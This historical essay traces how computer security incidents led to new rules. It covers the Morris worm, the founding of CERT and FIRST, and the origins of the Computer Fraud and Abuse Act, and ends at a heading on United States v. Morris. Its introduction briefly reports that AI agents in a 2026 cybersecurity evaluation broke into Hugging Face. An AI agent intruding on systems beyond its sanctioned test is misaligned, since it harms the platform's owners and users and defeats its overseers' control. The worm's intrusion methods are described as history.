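# How early security incidents shaped the rules of new computing technologies, from the Morris worm to AI agents

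## How an incident can change rules, and how to tell whether it did

Many of the rules that govern computer security appeared within months or years of a public failure in a technology that was still spreading. Some failures were followed by a new emergency team, others by a statute or a new habit among software makers. The usual first example is the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself from one computer to another over a network without human help. The latest is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

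People usually agree on the order of events but argue about whether the failure caused the rule or only came before it, and whether the rule was a suitable response to the failure.

New rules followed accidents before computers existed. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, gives nineteenth-century examples, including workplace safety regulation after mining accidents and mandatory safety equipment after railroad accidents. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call it "a commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. That assertion can still be wrong in a given case, and checking it requires some theory and a few definitions.

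### Terms

In a security incident, someone or something enters a computer system, disrupts it or makes it disclose data without permission, deliberately or by accident. Most incidents involve a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or technique that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it.

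A rule is a requirement that some authority can enforce, such as a statute, a regulation or a court order. A norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another but that has no legal force. Vendor practice is what a company that makes or hosts software chooses to do, such as how quickly it issues patches or which default settings it uses. Adoption means that people and organizations start using a technology and keep using it.

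One company's practice can become an industry norm and later a rule, and each step may have its own cause. Norms usually lack the signing date that a statute has, so their causes are much harder to identify.

### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives one of the most popular accounts of why policy changes when it does. Kingdon, who studied health care and transportation policy in the 1970s and 1980s, described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to believe need action. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and refine, sometimes for years before anyone else takes an interest. The politics stream contains public opinion, elections and changes of government.

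A policy window is the short period in which officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a motive to pass it. Windows open when an indicator changes, such as a rise in unemployment, or when something sudden happens. Someone then has to connect the proposal to the problem. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his description of how they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a suitable problem appears.

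The theory predicts that change either comes soon or has to wait for another window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many windows for major change open but most close unused, because attention often jumps to a different problem before anyone has solved the first. Kingdon wrote that advocates who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*). According to the same textbook chapter, support for new gun laws can rise by up to 20% after a mass shooting in the United States, but public interest generally fades within a month.

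The remedy adopted after an incident is likely to be one that already existed before the problem became urgent, because drafting a new one takes longer than attention lasts. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. A proposal can have all these virtues and still not address the cause of the incident that got it passed, since an advocate with a finished bill has every reason to argue that the latest disaster proves the need for it.

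DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 3,459 English-language journal articles that cited Kingdon's multiple streams framework between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 that applied it. They also repeat a long-standing complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. The explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a policy window was open is that a law passed. The framework is useful when there is separate, dated evidence of the attention, the draft and the political motive.

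### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term to crises and disasters. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that strikes a particular place or community of interest, and that officials and the public learn of at the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

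The condition about simultaneous knowledge matters a good deal for computing. A worm that stalls machines across a network meets it within hours, but a theft of customer records that only the company knows about, however large, does not meet it until somebody discloses the theft.

An incident that does vivid harm tends to draw press coverage, most of it negative. Critics present the event as proof that existing policy failed and propose a fix that they say would have prevented it. Supporters of the existing policy try to delay, because alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer with time. Birkland looked for effects within two years of an event, but allowed that some fade sooner and others take much longer to develop. By that rough standard, a computing statute passed eighteen months after an incident is a plausible product of it, but one passed nine years later needs documents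 linking the two.

Birkland's early work implied that an event teaches people about its causes, leaves fewer plausible explanations and so steers lawmakers towards a matching remedy. If that were right, remedies would tend to fit the incidents that prompted them. On Kingdon's account, they would tend to come from proposals that advocates had already prepared. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, largely adopted Kingdon's view and called the early theory "at best incomplete". In the revised account, an event first produces more explanations and proposals, and the range narrows over time as people learn which ideas are legally or politically hopeless. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they do not create policies on their own.

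The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the main example. The hijackers carried box cutters and sprays through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed screening and cockpit doors, but within weeks it also passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions, perhaps a majority, that the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year later and reported in 2004, after the main legislation had passed. Even within aviation security, Birkland found that the attacks revived many older ideas, such as better bomb detection and tighter checks on airport workers, and produced few new ones.

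The remedy also depends on who is acting, a point neither theory stresses. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and thin school budgets. Congress ended up with harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, largely because it could legislate about those things. It does not run schools, and the Constitution limits what it can do about entertainment. Institutions tend to use the tools they have, such as penalties for a legislature or default settings for a software maker.

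These theories rest on a small number of American cases, most of which left visible wreckage. Computer incidents often leave none, so the theories are more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting what will happen.

### Testing whether the incident caused the rule

Nobody can rerun history without the incident, so the next best way to test a claim that it changed the rules is to apply three checks. A drug scandal from the 1930s shows how the most useful check works.

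In 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the deaths at 105 and gives the usual account, that regulations did not then require toxicity testing before sale and that Congress passed the 1938 Act in reaction.

*Was the remedy already in preparation?* In this case it was. According to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, a trade publication's account and so a weaker source, the bill had already been delayed for five years when the outcry pushed it through. The outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions. The idea of a new law therefore came before the poisonings, but they probably explain when it passed and part of its content. The evidence supports this better than the broader claim that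 the disaster caused the Act.

The same check can disprove a claim, such as the common belief that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 brought down the American nuclear power industry. Birkland cites research by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that the closed circle of officials promoting nuclear power had collapsed by 1974 and that the civilian nuclear option was already effectively dead. The accident may have deepened the industry's decline, but it could not have started it.

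Dated drafts can show whether an idea came before an incident, and some exist for AI agents. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed that independent experts with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. It explicitly covered systems that a company uses only internally. The July attack may explain the timing of any audit requirement that followed, but the idea had been proposed six months earlier.

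*Did places without the incident introduce the same remedy?* If several countries or companies that had no incident made the same change at about the same time, some common pressure is a better explanation than the incident. But places that had no incident may still react to news of one, which makes them a poor comparison group. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, debates about nuclear power revived in the United States and Europe and reached different conclusions in different countries. Comparison is even harder on the internet, because a worm can strike everywhere at once. A change made elsewhere before the incident is strong evidence against the causal claim. If a later change copies the wording of the first response, it looks like imitation, which would make the incident an indirect cause.

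Another test is whether a later incident would have produced the rule anyway. Suppose incidents of a certain kind arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per year, and each has a probability *p* of leading to the rule. Without the famous incident, the expected wait for the rule is 1/(*rp*) years. If there is one incident every two years and each has a one-in-four chance of leading to the rule, the expected wait is eight years. If there is one a year and each has a one-in-two chance, the expected wait is only two years, and the famous incident mattered much less than it seemed to. Nobody can measure *r* and *p* precisely, but it is often possible to tell whether another incident was likely soon.

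The calculation covers only the date of the rule. If the rule had come later, policymakers would have chosen from different proposals, perhaps under a different government, so it might have taken another form. Even if a rule was bound to come eventually, the incident can still have fixed details that people lived with for decades.

### Judging proportion

Even if a causal claim passes the checks, the response to the incident may have been too harsh, too weak or aimed at the wrong thing. Judging this requires weighing four considerations.

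The first thing to measure is the size of the harm, and attention is a poor guide to it. Kingdon noted that an air crash draws more notice than scattered car accidents because it kills many people in one place, although flying is statistically safer. Birkland measured harm by deaths, property damage and the number of people an event might reasonably affect. The nearest equivalents in computing are machines disabled, hours of repair, money lost and people exposed. Each can mislead, since a stolen record does not always lead to fraud. Harm narrowly avoided also counts, though people will disagree about how much. After the accident at Three Mile Island, which by all accounts killed no one, the industry told Congress that the accident proved its layered safety systems worked.

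The next criterion is whether the remedy fits the cause. A good way to judge this is to ask whether the remedy would have prevented the incident or reduced the damage if it had been in force the day before. For the September 11 hijackings, locked cockpit doors meet this test, but better bomb detectors do not, because the hijackers used box cutters.

Evidence that the remedy worked is fairly scarce. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to reorganized institutions and tighter standards. These can look alike to an outsider. A quiet period afterwards is weak evidence that the response worked if the event was rare to begin with. If a kind of disaster happens on average once in twenty years, there is about a 78% chance of five years without one even if nobody does anything. Better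 evidence comes from smaller, more frequent events of the same kind, or from comparing people or organizations the rule covered with those it did not.

The last consideration is the burden on people who did no harm. Every air passenger queues for screening. In computing, an honest researcher may fear prosecution for probing a system, or a small firm may have to meet a standard written for large companies.

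These four do not add up to a score. A remedy that fits the cause and imposes little burden can be justified after a minor incident. A burdensome remedy that misses the cause is hard to defend, however terrible the incident was.

### The main incidents

The table lists the incidents that people most often credit with changing the rules, and that fame is itself a source of bias.

| Date | Incident | Rules or practices at issue |
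|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | The Morris worm spreads across the early internet | Emergency response, criminal law |
| 1990s | Exploits against web software circulate in public | Disclosure of vulnerabilities |
| 2001–2003 | The Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Blaster worms spread through Microsoft software | Patches and default settings |
| 2002 | Intruders reach payroll data on California state employees | Notification of breaches |
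| 2005 | ChoicePoint, a US data broker, discloses that fraudsters obtained personal records | Notification of breaches |
| 2019 | An intruder copies data that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud | Division of security duties between cloud provider and customer |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Testing and control of AI agents |

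## The Morris worm and the first emergency response teams

The internet of 1988 was mainly a network for American researchers. It joined over 500 smaller networks and about 60,000 computers, and by one estimate from that October it had over half a million users. These figures come from *Computer Security* (1989), a report that the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative agency of the US Congress, published seven months after the worm. GAO found that no organization ran the internet as a whole. Five federal agencies operated research networks on it, universities and regional groups operated others, and each site secured its own computers. Researchers who managed the machines part-time often did this work.

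An official at DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had created the original network, told GAO that decentralization had given the internet the flexibility to grow. Decentralization also meant that nobody was responsible for dealing with the worm when it appeared on 2 November.

### How the worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm. It attacked VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations that ran versions of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley, and it could break into them in four ways.

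The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging feature that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address, and many vendors and sites had left it switched on. The finger program, which answers requests for information about a computer's users, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the memory that determined which instruction the computer would run next. The worm also guessed passwords. It tried the account name, the user's own names and the account name backwards, then a list of 432 words it carried, then the computer's online dictionary. The fourth way in was "trusted hosts", a convenience that lets a user move between machines without typing a password.

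Once an attack succeeded, a 99-line program on the target machine fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine, and the new copy began searching for other machines to attack.

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, pieced together a chronology from email and mailing lists. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had helped to fight the worm. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) includes another chronology, which officials compiled from a meeting the following week. The main events were these, in US Eastern time:

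| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 2 November, about 5 p.m. | The worm starts running on a machine at Cornell |
| 6:30 p.m. | A machine at the University of Pittsburgh infects one at the RAND Corporation |
| 9 p.m. | Staff at Stanford discover the worm |
| 10:04 p.m. | The worm enters Berkeley's gateway machine, where staff soon notice the load |
| Thursday, 12:21 a.m. | The worm reaches Princeton's main computer, which later crashes |
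| 3:34 a.m. | Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posts an anonymous warning |
| 5:54 a.m. | Berkeley programmers send out a patch for sendmail |
| 11:30 a.m. | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between Arpanet, the original research network, and Milnet, its military counterpart |
| 2:50 p.m. | Purdue staff find the worm back on machines that have the sendmail patch |
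| 7:19 p.m. | Berkeley sends patches for both sendmail and finger, but they arrive corrupted |
| Friday, 5 a.m. | MIT programmers finish translating the worm back into readable code |
| 6 p.m. | The worm has gone from most sites |

The worm's release time is uncertain. Cornell's own investigators put it shortly after 7:26 p.m., according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), a summary of their findings for the university newspaper. That time is hard to reconcile with an infection at RAND an hour earlier.

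Most of the trouble came from how the worm handled repeat infections. Each copy normally checked for other copies on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would eventually shut down. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running. If a machine received 70 repeat infections, an average of 10 extra copies would stay for good, with the actual number usually between about 4 and 16.

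Seventy attempts was not unusual. One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If every attempt had planted a copy, about 32 copies would have kept running. Even the copies that were going to shut down did much of their password guessing first, and on a busy machine the check for other copies could fail. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal for that kind of machine at night.

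Spafford suggested that the rule may have been meant to keep defenders from using a fake worm to make real ones quit. If the odds had been one in a thousand, 70 attempts would have had about a 93% chance of leaving no permanent extra copy, and the worm might have spread for much longer before anyone noticed.

The people fighting the worm relied on the network it was clogging. Sudduth's warning took over a day to get through. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the worm's attack on the finger program by about 8 a.m. on Thursday, but colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT knew early on that the sendmail patch was not enough but never publicized this, so Purdue had to rediscover it that afternoon. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and did not get its first patch until Thursday evening.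 Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes.

### The disputed damage

Press accounts said that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. According to GAO, the number reportedly came from an estimate at MIT that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there. Someone then applied that 10% to the 60,000 computers on the internet. But not every site had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Spafford estimated that the worm had infected less than 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000.

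The same Harvard researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The range is so wide because nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected or how many hours people had spent on each. The total was certainly above $100,000, since NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time.

A computer security industry association estimated the worm's cost at $96 million. The Cornell investigators called this estimate "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving", according to Comer's *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989), an online posting that reproduced the university newspaper's article. Even if the worm infected 6,000 machines, the estimate would come to $16,000 per machine.

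The number of computers attacked is a poor measure of how much work the worm caused. Muuss (1988), who led a computer systems team at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, reported about 500 hours of work by the laboratory's response team and another 1,000 by other people, although the worm had attacked only one or two of the laboratory's computers. Most of the effort evidently went into checking and protecting the rest.

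The worm did not destroy files, intercept private mail or reveal passwords to anyone, but computer experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. According to a DARPA memo of 8 November, now in the Department of Defense file, a properly configured operating system would have prevented mass destruction of users' files even if the worm's author had wanted it. That was probably true of well-run machines, but GAO's evidence about part-time managers and weak passwords suggests that many were not well run, so the worm could probably have done much more damage.

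### The founding of CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a post-mortem on the worm. Over 75 researchers and administrators attended according to the proceedings, or about 50 according to Spafford. The participants agreed that an "old boy network" of computer scientists had beaten the worm with little help from government staff, and they made eleven recommendations. These included a 24-hour coordination center where site managers could report problems and get solutions, a response team of specialists whom the government could mobilize quickly, and a bank of telephone lines to broadcast news and patches if the network failed. The participants also asked for a single official press contact, because reporters had taken up so much time at almost every site.

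DARPA officials proposed a grander body, the National Computer Infection Action Team, on the same day. Generals and admirals would be at the top, with enough authority for the team to respond quickly. A working group of officials would come next, followed by a corps of "elite systems programmers" who would serve fixed terms and regard the appointment as an honor. The team would have a free telephone number and a backup computer that did not depend on the internet.

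The team DARPA actually set up was much humbler. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response that draws on interviews with its founders, describes how the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, began with "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Richard Pethia, a program manager at the institute, ran the team. Some of the original staff had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, an electrical engineer who happened to work for Pethia, answered the phones, took down the details and passed them to someone with the right knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start.

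CERT did not need to employ many experts because its job was to find them. DARPA (1988) argued in its announcement that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with so many kinds of computer. CERT enlisted over 100 specialists to be on call for problems in their fields. It had no authority over anyone and could only make recommendations.

Accounts disagree about when CERT was founded. GAO put it in mid-November 1988. Slayton and Clarke date the public announcement to 6 December and add that the first call came in that night, though one surviving copy of the press release is dated 13 December. Spafford, relying on a member of CERT's staff, wrote that DARPA created CERT because of a second incident. On 29 November an intruder used a flaw in the FTP file-transfer program to break into a computer on Milnet. Officials cut Milnet's links to Arpanet again and caused two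 days of confusion by describing the disconnection as a test.

According to the Department of Defense file, a review team of senior officials met on 14 November and recommended a national 24-hour coordination center. Their memo, which members approved by phone on 18 November, already mentions a prototype center that the Software Engineering Institute was starting for DARPA. Unless someone changed the text later, work on CERT had begun at least eleven days before the second break-in. DARPA probably decided in mid-November to create CERT, and the break-in may have hurried the announcement.

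The accounts differ less on staff numbers. GAO counted five people at the coordination center, while Slayton and Clarke say Pethia had found four part-timers by the end of the first week. If Pethia was the fifth, the two accounts agree. The team could also have changed by March 1989, when GAO was still gathering evidence.

These documents contain no sign of an earlier plan for such a team, so the worm passes the first test of whether an incident caused a rule. The closest thing to a rehearsal was a virus hoax in May 1988, from which DARPA learned some procedures that it used in November. Official concern about internet security may slightly predate the worm, because GAO began its study in response to a congressional request dated 14 October.

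The Morris worm probably brought forward the founding of CERT by months rather than decades, since the FTP break-in came less than four weeks later and another worm spread around the world within about a year. A team founded later could have been a different kind of body, perhaps one closer to DARPA's original plan.

Other agencies soon copied the idea. The Department of Energy began setting up its own team at Lawrence Livermore in February 1989. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the department had over 100,000 computers at more than 70 sites, so it had more machines than the entire internet did in 1988. The Defense Communications Agency opened a center for Milnet after realizing that nobody was distributing security fixes to the network's users.

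### Ethics statements and the Cornell investigation

Denning (1989) described a sharp public reaction to the worm that became a demand for awareness and accountability among computer users. In February 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a technical group that dealt with the internet's standards, issued a statement of ethics endorsing the view that it was unethical to purposely seek unauthorized access to the internet's resources, disrupt its intended use, waste resources, destroy the integrity of information or compromise users' privacy. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and several network groups also issued statements, which like the board's set norms rather than rules, and they encouraged universities to teach ethics to computer science students.

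They would probably not have stopped Morris. Cornell's computer science department already had a policy against computer abuse and had given him a copy. A university commission found that Morris had worked alone and had probably meant the worm to spread widely, though not to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to copy itself uncontrollably. Morris made only minimal efforts to halt it and told nobody in authority, which the commission called "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. The commission also rejected the argument that the worm had done a service by raising awareness of security, reasoning that society does not excuse burglary on those grounds. A federal court later convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

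The commission was more sympathetic to Morris on one point, finding it hard to blame him for keeping quiet about the flaws in Unix. Universities and software vendors disagreed about whether people should report such flaws, because a report might help attackers as much as defenders. Meredith quotes the commission's conclusion that Morris had worked where "there were no clear ground rules". The Internet Activities Board's statement did not help much, because it listed things people should not do but did not specify whom they should tell about a flaw. CERT was a more practical answer, because one of its functions was to receive information about vulnerabilities and coordinate the fixes.

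### From one team to many

CERT's founders never expected one team to serve every network. With help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, they held a workshop on incident response in the summer of 1989, and 79 people registered. A few months later, a worm called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected machines around the world on DECnet, a network separate from the internet. Scientists at different sites analyzed it independently, and their small errors hid the fact that they were all studying the same program.

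In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven founding members were US government agencies. In 1992 the system was renamed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, partly because the old name suggested that everything revolved around Pittsburgh. By March 1993 FIRST had 21 teams, all American except for five from Europe. By September 1996 it had 59 members. Of these 59, 42 were American, and 23 of the 59 were commercial.

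Slayton and Clarke show that response teams abroad often began with a local problem and some American encouragement. Denmark's academic network formed one in 1991, after two hackers in the country tried to get into NASA computers. In 1992 intruders used machines at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidized Australia's network connection, so the universities stood to lose research money if they failed to stop the attacks. The Australian government refused to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway in March 1993. The Japanese and Korean teams of 1996 explicitly copied CERT's model. The Morris worm was at most an indirect cause of all these teams, because it led to the creation of CERT, which other countries could imitate.

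The main obstacle to FIRST's growth was establishing trust between teams. A response team has to tell other teams about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and telling the wrong people can make an incident worse. The early members knew one another and built much of their trust over dinner after closed meetings, which was harder to do with a company applying from another continent. FIRST therefore required an existing member to nominate each applicant and at least two-thirds of its steering committee to approve. From 1998, applicants also had to supply an encryption key so that other teams could send them confidential messages and check that replies were genuine.

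Some of FIRST's leaders tried to write down how a good team behaves. In June 1998 they published RFC 2350 through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. RFC 2350 recommended that each team set up a secure way to communicate and state publicly whom it serves, who backs it and with what authority, and which kinds of incident it handles. In December, CERT published a handbook with a list of common services and advice on training.

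Publishing a policy did not guarantee that a team would follow it, and the standards did little for places that had no team. In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world faster than any before it, and FIRST took almost four days to collect and summarize its members' reports. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German academic network's team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

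European teams had meanwhile tried a central coordinator, EuroCERT, which closed in September 1999 after two years. Some teams found it too "top-down", and they could not agree on whether it should only pass on messages or also help with incidents. A more modest service, Trusted Introducer, replaced part of it a year later. It listed teams it recognized as genuine and, for a fee, checked whether a team followed accepted practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48 of them. Don Stikvoort, who ran the service with Kossakowski, called it "a boundary condition for trust" but did not think it created trust.

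In February 2003, fifteen teams from twelve Asian and Pacific economies founded their own organization, APCERT, which charged no fees and helped members translate for one another during incidents. Members also had to deal with political hostility, as patriotic hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites. Response teams and internet providers from all three countries still held a joint exercise in 2004, a year before their governments agreed that the teams should cooperate.

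Attempts to automate the work ran into the same difficulty. European teams designed a common format for incident data, but it had so many options that partners needed a separate agreement on how to use it. By 2005 the European and Asian groups had signed a memorandum of understanding, but most data sharing was still slow and depended on people who knew each other.

### Whether a team without authority was enough

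If CERT had existed on 1 November 1988, sites would probably have recovered from the worm sooner and with less duplicated work. Wang could have sent it the analysis of the finger attack, and Los Alamos could have called one number for a fix that it could trust. CERT would not have prevented the worm, which reached more than a thousand computers before anyone had distributed a patch. But it needed just a few staff and some telephones, and it gave no one else new duties, so it was a reasonable response to an incident that destroyed nothing.

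There is little evidence of how well the system of response teams worked in practice. The National Research Council noted in 1991 that none of the new teams had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the worm. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, CERT received calls from countries including Sweden, Singapore and Qatar, and many teams posted its advisory. This shows that people used the system, but nobody can say how much worse the virus would have been without it.

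CERT could do much less about patches. Berkeley fixed both program flaws within two days of the worm's appearance, and Sun Microsystems reportedly published a fix within five. But GAO heard that several other vendors still had not supplied patches more than a month after the worm. Many vendors preferred to wait for the next release of their software, which could take six to nine months.

Officials at one large vendor told GAO why it was slow to fix flaws. The vendor sold three or four designs of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single flaw could require about twelve different patches. It had to test each patch in case it opened a new security hole, it did not always know who its customers were, and sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Customers were also slow to install patches. Part-time managers put off the work or feared that an update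 would introduce new errors, and some sites did not know who their managers were.

In November and December 1988, intruders broke into computers through the FTP flaw, though Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Mitre, a research organization, installed the patch on many of its computers but missed one, and the intruders got in through it. Livermore patched its Berkeley Unix machines, but the vendor of its other computers had not yet produced a fix, and the laboratory could not write its own without the source code.

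GAO concluded that response teams were useful but not enough. It recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate an interagency group to serve as a "security focal point" for the whole internet. The group would set policy, including on fixes for software flaws, and keep the new teams from duplicating one another's work. Spafford also thought that CERT might be a step in the right direction but that "a more general solution is still needed". He worried that it covered only Arpanet and Milnet, though GAO understood CERT's mandate to include all of the internet's research users.

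The case against a stronger body is mostly practical. It would have had to give orders to over 500 independent networks, some of them abroad, which had never had a common manager. DARPA had warned in its memo of 8 November that any formal system must be at least as efficient as the informal one that had just stopped the worm. EuroCERT had no power to command anyone, and some teams still resented it. CERT's lack of authority may have helped its model spread, since a university or a foreign government could copy CERT or call it without submitting to anyone.

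But that argument applies mainly to authority over the sites. GAO's complaint holds up better for authority over vendors. A public deadline for security patches would have addressed a cause of the later break-ins without putting anyone in charge of the internet. It would also have burdened companies with a dozen versions to fix, and a rushed patch can do harm. CERT could urge vendors to hurry, but it could not penalize them for delay.

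## Criminal law against computer intrusion

CERT could not punish anyone, but federal prosecutors could bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US criminal statute against unauthorized access to computers. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, expanding a shorter 1984 act. The worm came two years later, so it did not cause the law, but it did lead to the first major ruling on what the law meant. The law is usually explained as a response to a film and a group of young hackers from Milwaukee.

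### *WarGames* and the 414s

The 414s, a group named after Milwaukee's telephone area code, broke into dozens of computers in 1982 and 1983, including machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a large bank and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center. They used home computers and modems, and often got in with default passwords from the manufacturer's manuals. At Sloan-Kettering they accidentally deleted billing records, doing about $1,500 of damage. Three of them pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls, which suggests that existing laws were poorly suited to computer intrusion.

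*WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, came out in June 1983. It is the kind of symbol that Kingdon counted as a focusing event, though not itself a security incident, and the 414s made its plot look plausible. President Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in could happen. According to FindLaw, Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* recounts that a congressional hearing on computer security opened with a clip from the film that year. One of the 414s testified to a House subcommittee in September. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 paper from Los Alamos, counted six computer crime bills introduced in the House during the session.

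But legislators were already working on computer crime laws. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a 23 September 1982 hearing on a federal computer crime bill, more than eight months before the film's release. Florida had passed a computer crime law in 1978. GAO found that 48 states had one by 1989, although some passed theirs after the publicity.

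Prosecutors also wanted a statute for their own reasons. The film and the 414s probably hastened the law, but the idea did not come from them. In 1983 the Justice Department complained that it had to fit the "square peg of computer fraud into the round hole" of theft or embezzlement. By the following spring the department and Congress were competing to write the law. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later the Chief Justice, noted in *Computer Crime Legislation* (1984) that Representative William Hughes would take up his own bill on 26 April unless the administration submitted one first.

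The 1984 act was narrow. It made it a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without authorization, and a misdemeanor to get into financial records or credit histories or to trespass in a government computer.

Outsiders were probably the wrong target. The subcommittee that heard from the 414s concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984) that people with authorized access posed the greatest threat, despite the media's attention to hackers. It recommended staff clearances, training and a national commission. But Congress could pass a criminal law much more easily than it could get thousands of organizations to change their passwords.

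### What the 1986 act prohibited

The 1986 act revised the three existing offenses and added three more:

| Offense | Required state of mind | Penalty for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining classified information | Knowing access, with reason to believe the information could harm the US or help a foreign nation | Felony |
| Obtaining financial or credit records | Intentional access | Misdemeanor |
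| Trespassing in a federal government computer | Intentional access | Misdemeanor |
| Using a computer to commit fraud (new) | Knowledge and intent to defraud | Felony, up to five years |
| Altering or destroying data, or preventing authorized use (new) | Intentional access; the text was unclear about damage | Felony, up to five years |
| Trafficking in passwords (new) | Knowledge and intent to defraud | Misdemeanor |

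The damage offense covered "federal interest computers", meaning computers used by the government or a financial institution, or computers in different states used together in committing the offense. Prosecutors had to show losses of at least $1,000 in a year, but they could combine several victims' losses and include lost computer time. They did not have to show any financial loss if the tampering could affect a patient's medical care.

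The medical exception came directly from the 414s. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. 99-432* (1986), the Judiciary Committee recalled that the group had reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients and could have altered the doses. The committee had weaker evidence on the overall scale of computer crime, relying on an American Bar Association survey that 283 of about 1,000 organizations answered. Over a quarter of the respondents reported losses, totaling between $145 million and $730 million.

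The committee wanted a limited law and rejected proposals for "as sweeping a Federal statute as possible." It agreed with the survey's respondents that computer owners were mainly responsible for preventing crime. It also kept the trespass offense from covering government employees who merely looked at the wrong files in their own department, partly to protect whistleblowers.

The drafting was less careful than the committee's reasoning. The act did not define "access" or "without authorization". It defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", but did not explain what determined entitlement.

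These gaps made it unclear whether the law covered the worm. GAO was unsure whether sending a harmful program by email, which anyone on the network was allowed to use, would count as unauthorized access. It also doubted that merely slowing a computer would "prevent authorized use". By late March 1989, nearly five months after the worm, prosecutors had not indicted anyone.

### *United States v. Morris*

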